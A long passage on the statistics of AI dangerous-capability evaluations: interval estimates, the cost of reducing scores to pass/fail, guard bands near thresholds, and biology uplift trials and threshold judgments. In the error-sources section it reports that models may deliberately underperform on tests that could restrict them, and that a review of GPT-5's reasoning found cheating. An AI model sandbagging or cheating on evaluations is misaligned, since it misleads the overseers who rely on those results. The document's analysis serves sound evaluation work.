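log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = θ_j
θ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Group j has n_j tasks and a true success rate p_j. The second line converts that rate to an unbounded scale, where μ is the typical level and σ is how much the groups differ. The analysis estimates μ, σ and all the success rates together, so each group's estimate draws on the others. This moves the estimate for a group with three tasks a long way towards the average, but hardly changes the estimate for a group with 300.

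Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. A pooled score on a biology test could mislead in the same way if the test had many textbook questions and only a few on laboratory troubleshooting.

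The method also suits uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a hierarchical model to compare novices who had a language model with novices who had the internet across five tasks, allowing for differences in participants' skill. A separate analysis used the furthest step each person reached, so people who didn't finish still contributed information.

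One of the *HiBayES* rules seems unsafe for this purpose, though. It treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on ten tasks has such a wide interval that it could easily contain a much stronger model's, which would be no evidence that the two are equally capable.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not most other kinds of error. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many independent tasks. When METR enlarged its suite by a third in January 2026 and roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, its confidence intervals for recent models became significantly narrower.

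| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | How it shows | Would more tasks cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The score rises when testers change the prompts, tools or settings | No |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | The model's reasoning mentions it, or the model fails easy tasks and solves hard ones | No |
| Errors by human or AI graders | Either way | Experts re-grade a sample and disagree with the grader | No |
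| Noisy human baselines | Either way | People's times or scores on the same task differ widely | Only partly; more people per task help more |
| Choice of statistical model | Either way | Other reasonable models give a different answer | Partly, if the new tasks fill gaps in the range |

**Weak elicitation.** In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged 20.4% at temperature zero and 31.4% at temperature one with the same harness. A tester who ran it only at temperature zero could have reported about 20%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 24%. That interval would have been correct for that setting, but the model could do far better. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected the results much more than the model version did. When METR measures time horizons, it first uses a small separate set of tasks to choose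 the harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs each task in the main test six times and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget.

Extra attempts raise the score too. DeepSWE-preview's score rose from 34.4% to 52.9% when it had five attempts per task and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. A cutoff set for a single attempt therefore doesn't suit a five-attempt score.

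A model may underperform on purpose in a test that could lead to restrictions on it. If the model in the example deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could have solved, its real rate would be 51%, just over the cutoff. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on GPT-5. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the measurements might mislead. The review works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answers.

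**Grading errors.** The review of GPT-5's reasoning also turned up many cases of cheating, which inflate a score if the grader counts them as successes. Graders can also reject good work. If a grader rejects a share m of correct solutions and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the true rate p follows from the observed rate q:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 2% of wrong ones, an observed score of 46% implies a true rate of 50%, exactly at the cutoff. The developer has to estimate both error rates from a sample that experts have graded, which adds uncertainty. AI graders can also have consistent biases. According to AISI, some studies suggest that they favour longer outputs and outputs from models of their own family. AISI proposes a Bayesian model that estimates the grader's reliability and the tested model's performance together.

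**Noisy human baselines** matter to the example if the 50% cutoff is the average score of a group of experts. If that average has a standard error of 5 points, the chance that the model matches the experts is about 29%, up from 22%. Time horizons depend even more on human data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of METR's tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. METR estimates that four-fifths of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of those expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

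METR averages only the successful human attempts. Taking the failures into account moves the score in the other direction, raising horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). In the same analysis, random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the trend is more reliable than a comparison with a fixed cutoff.

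The score depends on the choice of statistical model. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting its success curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most results stayed within the published interval, which was very wide. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

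Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better. This weakens the case that the time horizon is an evenly spaced scale. More generally, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that any score is evidence of ability only under some theory of what ability is, and show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

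The simple 46% result also depends on assumptions. Suppose the developer had forecast from smaller models that this one would score 55%, give or take 10 points. If that forecast replaces the flat prior, the chance that the true rate is at least 50% rises from 22% to 33%.

### When the error runs one way

In a score of "46%, interval 36% to 56%", 56% is the top of the range for this model under this set-up, but readers will take it as roughly the most the model can do. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both lower the score, and the interval doesn't account for either. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer should disclose the elicitation conditions and publish its result as a lower bound, which is how OpenAI treats its own results.

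For the grouped tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 46 − 1.645 × 5.2, or about 37%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is at least 37%, if the grading is sound. To say how high the rate could be, the developer needs an estimate of the elicitation gap, the number of points that better elicitation would add.

| Assumed elicitation gap | Best estimate of the true rate | Chance that it is 50% or more |
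|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 22% |
| 2 points | 48% | 35% |
| 5 points | 51% | 58% |
| 10 points | 56% | 87% |

If the developer considers every gap from 0 to 10 points equally plausible, it can combine that range with the sampling error. The 95% interval then runs from 39% to 63%, or from 7 points below the reported score to 17 above it. The chance that the true rate is at or above the cutoff becomes 57%, so a fairly modest allowance for elicitation has changed the estimate from probably below the cutoff to slightly more likely than not at or above it. Testing another thousand tasks with the same harness wouldn't have revealed this.

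Sampling error can be lopsided too, especially near a test's ceiling. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a nearly saturated test with few very long tasks. Writing "12 hours, give or take 30" would give roughly the right width, but it would include negative times and hide how much further the uncertainty extends upwards than downwards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the problem is unlikely to go away soon.

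The range for the elicitation gap is the least well-supported input to the calculation. Developers can estimate it by trying several harnesses, settings and token budgets on a separate set of tasks and recording how much the score rises. They can also look at how much more capability outsiders later elicited from earlier models. Experiments measure only the improvements that testers thought to try, so the top of the range is partly a judgement. A developer can explain its figure and show how the result changes if the gap is twice as large. If it can't defend any upper figure, it should report the 37% as a lower bound and give no upper bound.

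## What is lost when a score is cut into pass and fail

A developer can measure a score, estimate its error and still publish only "crossed" or "not crossed". Researchers in medicine and psychology have similarly dichotomized their measurements for decades, sorting people into "high" and "low" groups by a blood test or a questionnaire. Statisticians in those fields have worked out in some detail what is lost by doing this.

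### How much survives the cut

Suppose that a measure X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that an outcome Y tends to rise with it in a straight line. X might be a model's test score and Y the uplift people get from the model. X then accounts for some part of the variation in Y. Researchers who replace X with two categories, above and below a cut, keep only a fraction of that part:

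share kept = φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

Here c is the distance from the average to the cut, in standard deviations. Φ(c) is the proportion of cases below the cut, 1 − Φ(c) is the proportion above it, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut.

Every case on the same side of the cut gets the same label, so the labels preserve only the difference in X between the average case above the cut and the average case below it. The formula gives the share of X's variance that lies between the two groups, and the cut discards the variance within them. With a cut at the median, each group's average is about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, so the share is about 0.8 squared, or 0.64. A cut far from the middle puts nearly every case in one group, so the labels hardly vary.

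| Position of the cut | Cases above it | Share kept | Cases needed to match 100 with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median | 50% | 64% (exactly 2/π) | 157 |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 58% | 172 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 27% | 372 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2% | 13% | 763 |

The last column is an approximation that works best for weak relationships. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives an example in which two variables have a correlation of 0.30 and a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship with a standard test. A cut at the median lowers that chance to 57%, the same as a study of 50 people using the original scores. A cut one standard deviation from the mean lowers it to 43%, equivalent to a study of 35 people using the original scores.

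The bottom rows of the table probably matter most for AI, because developers usually set the cutoff for a dangerous capability well above the average model's score, where they expect most models to fall short. Suppose researchers had test scores and uplift results for 80 models, and the cutoff lay two standard deviations above the average. Recording only whether each model passed or failed would leave the researchers with about as much evidence as they would get from ten models with exact scores. Nobody has uplift results for anywhere near 80 frontier models.

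The percentages are only a guide, since AI models aren't random draws from a bell curve. Cohen thought that in real data the correlation left after the cut might be 1% to 15% higher than his constants imply.

### What medical researchers learned

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, showed how easily a cut can change a study's conclusion. They simulated a sample of 50 people from a population in which two variables were related. The correlation in the sample was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong only 3% of the time. Most researchers would accept that as evidence of a relationship. When they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, which most researchers would not accept. Splitting both variables reduced the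 correlation to 0.06.

Splitting real scores into two groups can lose more information than the formula predicts. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane’el and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of how accurately 612 people read food labels. Health literacy scores accounted for 8.8% of the variation in accuracy. Splitting people into "high" and "low" health literacy reduced this to 2.0%, although the formula predicts about 5% for a cut at that point. The relationship was curved, which two groups can't show, and this probably explains much of the gap. Accuracy rose with health literacy among people with low scores, levelled off, and fell slightly at the top.

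*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes an analysis of patients with a chronic liver disease. A model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, explained 31% more of the variability than one that split patients at the median. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) used a trial in the same disease as its case study.

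A cut can also create an effect that isn't there. In another example, MacCallum's team built a sample in which variable B was related to the outcome only because it overlapped with variable A. An analysis of the full scores correctly found no separate effect of B. When both variables were split at their medians, B had a statistically significant effect, because people in A's "high" group still differed on A and B picked up some of that difference. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake when checking whether a biology test predicts uplift better than general ability alone. If the evaluator records general ability only as "above" or "below", the biology test may seem to help merely because its scores rise with general ability.

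The worst results come from choosing the cut after looking at the data. Some researchers try every possible cut and keep the one with the smallest p-value. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020), in *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, report that this raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to around 40%, about the same as running ten independent tests and publishing the best. It also greatly exaggerates the difference between the groups. Altman (1991) had already called the practice a serious problem in *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter to a cancer journal. In the guidance for tumour marker studies, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) ask researchers to state their cutpoints and how they chose them. They say that a split at the median or another percentile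 chosen beforehand introduces no bias, but they strongly discourage it because it wastes information.

AI developers are usually tempted the other way, towards finding no danger. Suppose a model scores 46% and its developer could reasonably argue for a cutoff of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60%. By choosing any of the last three, the developer can report "not crossed". Fixing the cutoff before the test, as OpenAI does, removes this choice. Publishing the score also helps, because readers can then apply the cutoff they find best justified.

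### From a test result to the probability of danger

The medical research mostly concerns relationships across many patients, but a reader of an AI developer's report usually wants to know how much the result should change their opinion of one model.

Suppose models with some dangerous ability score 60 on average on a test, and models without it score 40. Within each group, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The cutoff is 50, and before the test, a new model has a 10% chance of having the ability.

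Among 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The cutoff lies between the two groups' average scores, one standard deviation from each, so 84% of each group falls on the correct side. The test therefore reports "crossed" for 84 dangerous and 143 safe models, and "not crossed" for 16 dangerous and 757 safe ones. A result of "crossed" raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 37%, and "not crossed" lowers it to 2%.

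With the actual score, a reader can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. For these two bell curves it is

likelihood ratio = e^((score − 50)/5)

A score of 50 is equally probable in both groups, so the ratio there is 1. Every further five points multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The reader multiplies the odds of danger before the test by the ratio to get the new odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For a score of 49 the ratio is 0.82, so the new odds are 0.091, a chance of about 8%.

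| Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "not crossed" | 0.19 | 2% |
| Verdict "crossed" | 5.3 | 37% |
| Score of 30 | 0.018 | 0.2% |
| Score of 46 | 0.45 | 5% |
| Score of 49 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Score of 51 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Score of 75 | 148 | 94% |

Scores of 49 and 51 receive opposite verdicts even though they are nearly the same evidence. Pass-fail reporting also hides the difference between scores of 30 and 49, although the chance of danger is about forty times higher at 49.

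Of all the models marked "not crossed", 2% are dangerous. That figure is correct as an average over models that scored far below the cutoff and models that scored just below it, but it understates the risk for any model that scored between about 42 and 50. About four-fifths of the dangerous models below the cutoff have scores in that range. A reader who could see the scores would know to look for them there.

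In the example, the score is much more useful than the verdict, even though the example assumes that a model either has the dangerous ability or doesn't. This is because the test is imperfect, and a score far from the cutoff is clearer evidence of whether the model has the ability than a score close to it.

These figures depend on assumptions that a developer would have to defend. The averages, the spread and the 10% starting point are invented for this example, and nobody has a large sample of models known to be dangerous to estimate them from. The probabilities for extreme scores depend most on the shape of the curves. If the safe models had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, they would get high scores much more often, and a score of 75 would give a 45% chance of danger instead of 94%. The figure for "crossed" would change much less, from 37% to 27%.

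### Distance, trend and combination

Besides the distance from the threshold, a verdict leaves out the trend between models. Suppose four successive models solve 16%, 26%, 36% and 46% of the tasks. A straight line through these scores predicts 56% for the next model. If each score has a standard error of 5.2 points, as for the grouped tasks earlier, there is about an 83% chance that the next model's true rate is at least 50%, provided the linear trend continues. A developer who knows this can start building safeguards now. But the verdict is "not crossed" all four times, so someone who has only the verdicts can't tell whether the scores were rising. Even after a model crosses the threshold, they can tell only that the crossing happened somewhere between that model and the one before it.

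The loss is largest when a developer combines several tests. The table extends the example to three tests, each with the same averages, spread and cutoff. It assumes the tests are independent within each group, so among dangerous models, for example, a high score on one test doesn't make a high score on another more likely. A reader can then multiply the tests' likelihood ratios.

| Scores on the three tests | Number of cutoffs crossed | Chance of danger, from the scores | Chance of danger, from the verdicts |
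|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 49 | 0 | 6% | 0.07% |
| 49, 49, 75 | 1 | 92% | 2% |
| 51, 30, 30 | 1 | under 0.01% | 2% |

Three near misses look overwhelmingly reassuring when they are reported only as three verdicts of "not crossed". The models in the other two rows get the same verdicts as each other, though one is almost certainly dangerous and the other almost certainly isn't. A cautious developer could apply safeguards whenever a model crosses any one cutoff. That rule would cover the model with the 75, but it would also cover the model that scored 51, 30 and 30, and it would miss the model with three scores of 49.

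Real tests of the same ability are seldom independent. Weak elicitation, for example, would lower all three scores together. If the tests repeated one another, three results would leave the chance of danger the same as after one test, at 8% for scores of 49 and 2% for verdicts of "not crossed". Researchers need scores from many models to find out how much the tests overlap, and verdicts would give them much less information.

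Medical researchers have had the same problem when pooling studies. Schmitz, Adams and Walsh (2012), in *The use of continuous data versus binary data in MTC models*, combined 16 randomized trials to compare five drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. They analyzed patients' percentage improvement on a disability questionnaire, then repeated the analysis with a yes-or-no record of whether patients had improved by at least 20% or 50%. They made the same comparison for a second measure, based on joint counts and other signs of the disease. For both measures, the graded data showed every difference between treatments that the yes-or-no data did, plus others. The estimates also depended on where they put the cut.

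Pooling gets harder still if each study uses its own cutpoint. The REMARK guidance notes that studies of bladder cancer used cutpoints from 1% to 75% to classify staining for the protein p53 as "positive". For one breast cancer marker, researchers had used nineteen different cutpoints, and had chosen several of them because they gave the best result. Riley, Abrams and colleagues (2003), in *Reporting of prognostic markers*, recommend reporting results on the original scale, and point out that exact measurements for each patient would let others redo the analysis with a common cutpoint. AI developers also use different thresholds, so their results are hard to pool when they publish only pass-fail verdicts.

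### When categories are a reasonable choice

Researchers have long heard these objections, and many still divide continuous measures into categories. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* (Turner, Dobson and Pocock, 2010) examined 58 articles on risk factors measured on a continuous scale. Half reported only an analysis in categories, and 14% analysed the main risk factor without any categories. Some of this categorising must be habit, but there are also good reasons for it.

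Categories require fewer assumptions about the shape of a relationship. Fitting a straight line to curved data gives wrong answers, but comparing two groups at least gives a correct average for each. In the likelihood example, a mistake about the spread of the safe models' scores halved the calculated chance of danger at a score of 75 but moved the figure for the pass-fail verdict by only ten points. So a developer with little idea how scores are distributed far from the average shouldn't publish "94%" based on a formula, though it can still publish the score of 75.

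Using more than two categories is a good compromise. Dividing a normally distributed measure into three equal groups keeps 79% of the information about a straight-line relationship. Four groups keep 86% and five keep 90%. Altman and Royston likewise say the loss with four or five groups can be quite small. A developer that doesn't trust its test to the nearest point could report bands, as long as some boundaries lie below the cutoff, where most models score.

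A single cut works best when the danger jumps at some level of ability. The abstract of *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) allows dichotomizing a measure only if it is highly skewed or its relationship with the other variable is nonlinear. For example, an attack might have one essential step, so that a model adds almost nothing if it can't do that step and a lot if it can. A cut at that level would describe the danger well, but the developer has to know where the jump is, and the test has to measure the ability with little error. If dangerous models averaged 80 and safe ones 20, each group with a spread of 10, hardly any model would score near 50, so the verdict would be nearly as informative as the score. Cohen accepted that a cut can strengthen a correlation when the relationship is a step, but he thought it much better even then to keep the scores and fit the right curve.

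Ease of use is probably the most popular reason for cutting scores into categories. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* (Frøslie, Røislien and colleagues, 2010) notes that categories are easier to present and resemble the decisions doctors make. A doctor may prescribe a drug if a patient's blood pressure is over 160, and a developer may switch on a filter if a model scores over 50. This is a good argument for using a category when making the decision, but not for discarding the number before then. The REMARK guidance recommends analysing the full measurements and presenting the results in categories afterwards.

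*Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes how to estimate the proportion of a group that falls below a cutoff without counting who does. For example, researchers can estimate the proportion of babies who weigh less than 2,500 grams from the mean and standard deviation of all the birth weights. The result is easy to understand and as precise as a comparison of means. An AI developer does something similar when it uses the full test result to calculate the chance that a model's true rate is above a cutoff.

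Even simple categories can mislead if the comparison group is an odd choice. In a study of some 23,000 pregnant women, the odds of an unusually heavy baby were reported as 4.6 times higher for the heaviest women than for the "underweight" group. Frøslie and her co-authors reanalysed the study and found that the odds were only twice as high when the heaviest women were compared with women of normal weight. Both figures are correct, but most readers would want the comparison with normal weight. Thresholds for AI uplift have the same weakness, because each company chooses its own baseline.

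The most serious defence of cutting scores is that outcome data can be too scarce for a more detailed model. Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, studied infections caught in a heart unit, where only 16 of 870 patients had one. By a common rule of thumb, a statistical model with four risk factors needs about 40 cases, and with 16 it might mostly be fitting noise. The researchers therefore chose cuts in advance on medical grounds, such as a stay of more than five days, and gave each patient one point for every risk factor present. No one with zero points had an infection, and each point multiplied the odds of infection by about two and a half.

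AI developers have even less data, because they have no record of catastrophes from which to learn how risk rises with a test score. Any smooth curve they draw from score to harm therefore relies on assumptions, and a few cuts that experts have justified in advance may be a sounder basis for action. Developers can use such cuts and still report the scores. The hospital kept the exact length of each patient's stay, so a later study with more infections could use it. The researchers also kept some gradation by adding up four cuts to make a scale from 0 to 4, and the risk of infection rose along it.

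## Handling a result near the threshold

The model that solved 92 of 200 tasks scored below its 50% cutoff, but its true success rate could easily be above it. The developer can treat the model as above the cutoff and switch on the safeguards, treat it as below and carry on, run more tests, or report the result as not resolved. "Not resolved" may be the most honest report, but somebody still has to decide who can use the model in the meantime, so a developer that allows this result needs a rule for handling it.

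### Deciding who bears the error

Factory inspectors have the same problem when a part must not exceed a certain width and the gauge shows it just under the limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from an international committee on measurement, sets out the possible rules. Under simple acceptance, the inspector passes any part that measures within the limit, so a part exactly at the limit has about an even chance of passing. Under guarded acceptance, the part must measure inside the limit by a margin, or "guard band". Fewer bad parts reach customers, but the manufacturer scraps more good ones. Under guarded rejection, the inspector rejects a part only if it measures over the limit by a margin. Police do something similar when they ticket only drivers whose measured speed exceeds the limit by more than the radar's likely error.

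The safety margin in a dangerous capability evaluation works like the guard band in guarded acceptance. It puts most of the burden of error on the developer, which will sometimes restrict a model that didn't need it. If the developer instead waits for proof that the model is over the threshold, most of that burden falls on the public.

For 95% confidence on one side, the margin is 1.645 standard errors. On the 200-task test, that is

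1.645 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200) = 5.8 percentage points

The developer can rule out a crossing of the cutoff if the model solves 88 tasks or fewer, and confirm one if it solves 112 or more. Any result from 89 to 111, including 92, is unresolved. An exact calculation moves the limits to 87 and 113. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would get each verdict.

| True success rate | Below a plain 50% cutoff | Ruled out (88 or fewer) | Not resolved | Confirmed (112 or more) |
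|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.8% | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 46% | 86% | 31% | 69% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 47% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 54% | 11% | 0.3% | 69% | 31% |
| 60% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 11% | 89% |

A plain cutoff would clear a model with a true rate of 54% about one time in nine. The safety margin almost eliminates that mistake, but it denies clearance to a model with a true rate of 46% more than two-thirds of the time. The right margin depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

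More testing shrinks the unresolved zone. A score of 46% on about 420 independent tasks would be enough to rule out the cutoff. But even if 46% is the true rate, the score on a new set of tasks is about as likely to be above 46% as below, so 420 tasks give only an even chance of ruling it out. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about 960. If the tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, both numbers are 2.2 times as large.

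Extra tasks still can't make up for weak elicitation. A developer that allows 5 points for it could rule out the model reaching the cutoff only if the model solved 78 tasks or fewer on the original test.

### Treating an unresolved model as over the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company either to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold or to treat it as having crossed the threshold. This is guarded acceptance with the margin described in words rather than given as a number. Anthropic said the margin allowed for later improvements by customers who might fine-tune the model or thieves who might steal it and build on it, but that these effects were very hard to estimate. If a model was just below the threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit how much further Anthropic trained its models until the stronger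 safeguards were ready.

The policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This stricter set of safeguards includes filters on dangerous biology requests and better protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic had tested the model with uplift trials, virology tasks and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that required ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in an interview copied on the Longterm Wiki that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that making something like COVID "might be possible".

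OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, it restricted Astra before deciding whether the model was at the Critical level.

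The case for precautionary activation is strong when the safeguards are ready and fairly cheap. The developer can act without first settling a dispute about a borderline result, and it can release the model without waiting for a long study. One drawback is that the developer then has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model is over a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of its staff's time, but it gives competitors and governments less evidence for deciding whether to act themselves.

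An active safeguard may also not cover every user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company first deployed models with the filters in May 2025, but the filters did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had taken a precautionary approach to Opus 4 would have overestimated the protection.

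### Setting an alert below the line

A developer can also prepare for a close result by setting an earlier alert threshold, as Google DeepMind does. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first level of cyber uplift, but not the level itself. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar checkpoint for AI research. Anthropic considered the higher thresholds ruled out as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

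An alert must come early enough to allow for both measurement error and the next model's progress. Suppose each new model gains 10 points, as in the earlier series of 16%, 26%, 36% and 46%. To get one model's notice before the 50% cutoff, the developer needs to subtract 10 points for the next model's gain and 5.8 points for measurement error, which puts the alert at roughly 34%. The third model would have triggered it. Only the fourth model would have triggered an alert at 45%, and its score was already too close to the cutoff to tell which side it was on. If progress speeds up, even the 34% alert may be too late, so a developer should recalculate it as new scores come in.

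### The zone of ambiguity in biology

The thresholds in biology have been much harder to apply than the 50% cutoff in the example. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. The company had supported an extensive trial with hands-on laboratory work, but it found those results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

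Anthropic did not name the trial, but the description fits one that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, it was the largest trial of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks without human guidance. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the samples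 without knowing which group they came from.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

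The main result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate by three-quarters, and also with their having more than doubled it. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no important help.

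The trial is much better evidence against the large effect that many experts had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the outcome from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would succeed. Four of that group's 77 participants did, which suggests a true rate of between about 2% and 13%, so the trial comfortably ruled out 27% for these models and this set-up. Whether a result is "ambiguous" depends on the size of effect that would matter. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help", but it doesn't specify how much help is significant.

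The more graded results suggested some benefit from models. At 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through. For each of the four tasks divided into steps, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. These results don't show whether the people with models would have finished if they had had a few more weeks.

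The trial's results could understate or overstate what would happen outside it. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more help from the models. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so success in the trial does not mean someone could carry out a whole project. The paper warns against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

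Computer-based tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Those tasks required no practical skill with cells or equipment. A developer relying only on them would probably conclude that the models gave substantial uplift, but one relying only on the main laboratory result might conclude that they gave none.

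More testing would help, but a large trial takes too long to fit between finishing a model and launching it. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's co-authors, explains that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether people are interpreting the quick tests correctly. Developers would still use the quick tests for each release and would build safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them.

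The proposal is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards if the next trial goes badly. As the author acknowledges, it doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take the release back.

### The CB-1 and CB-2 judgments

Anthropic has since judged several stronger models against two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

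On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". The table shows some of the evidence.

| Threshold | Evidence | Result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
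| CB-1 | Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 |
| CB-2 | Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of skilled people | The 75th percentile |
| CB-2 | Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Above a specialized model | The specialized model's score |
| Both | Biology experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | None given |

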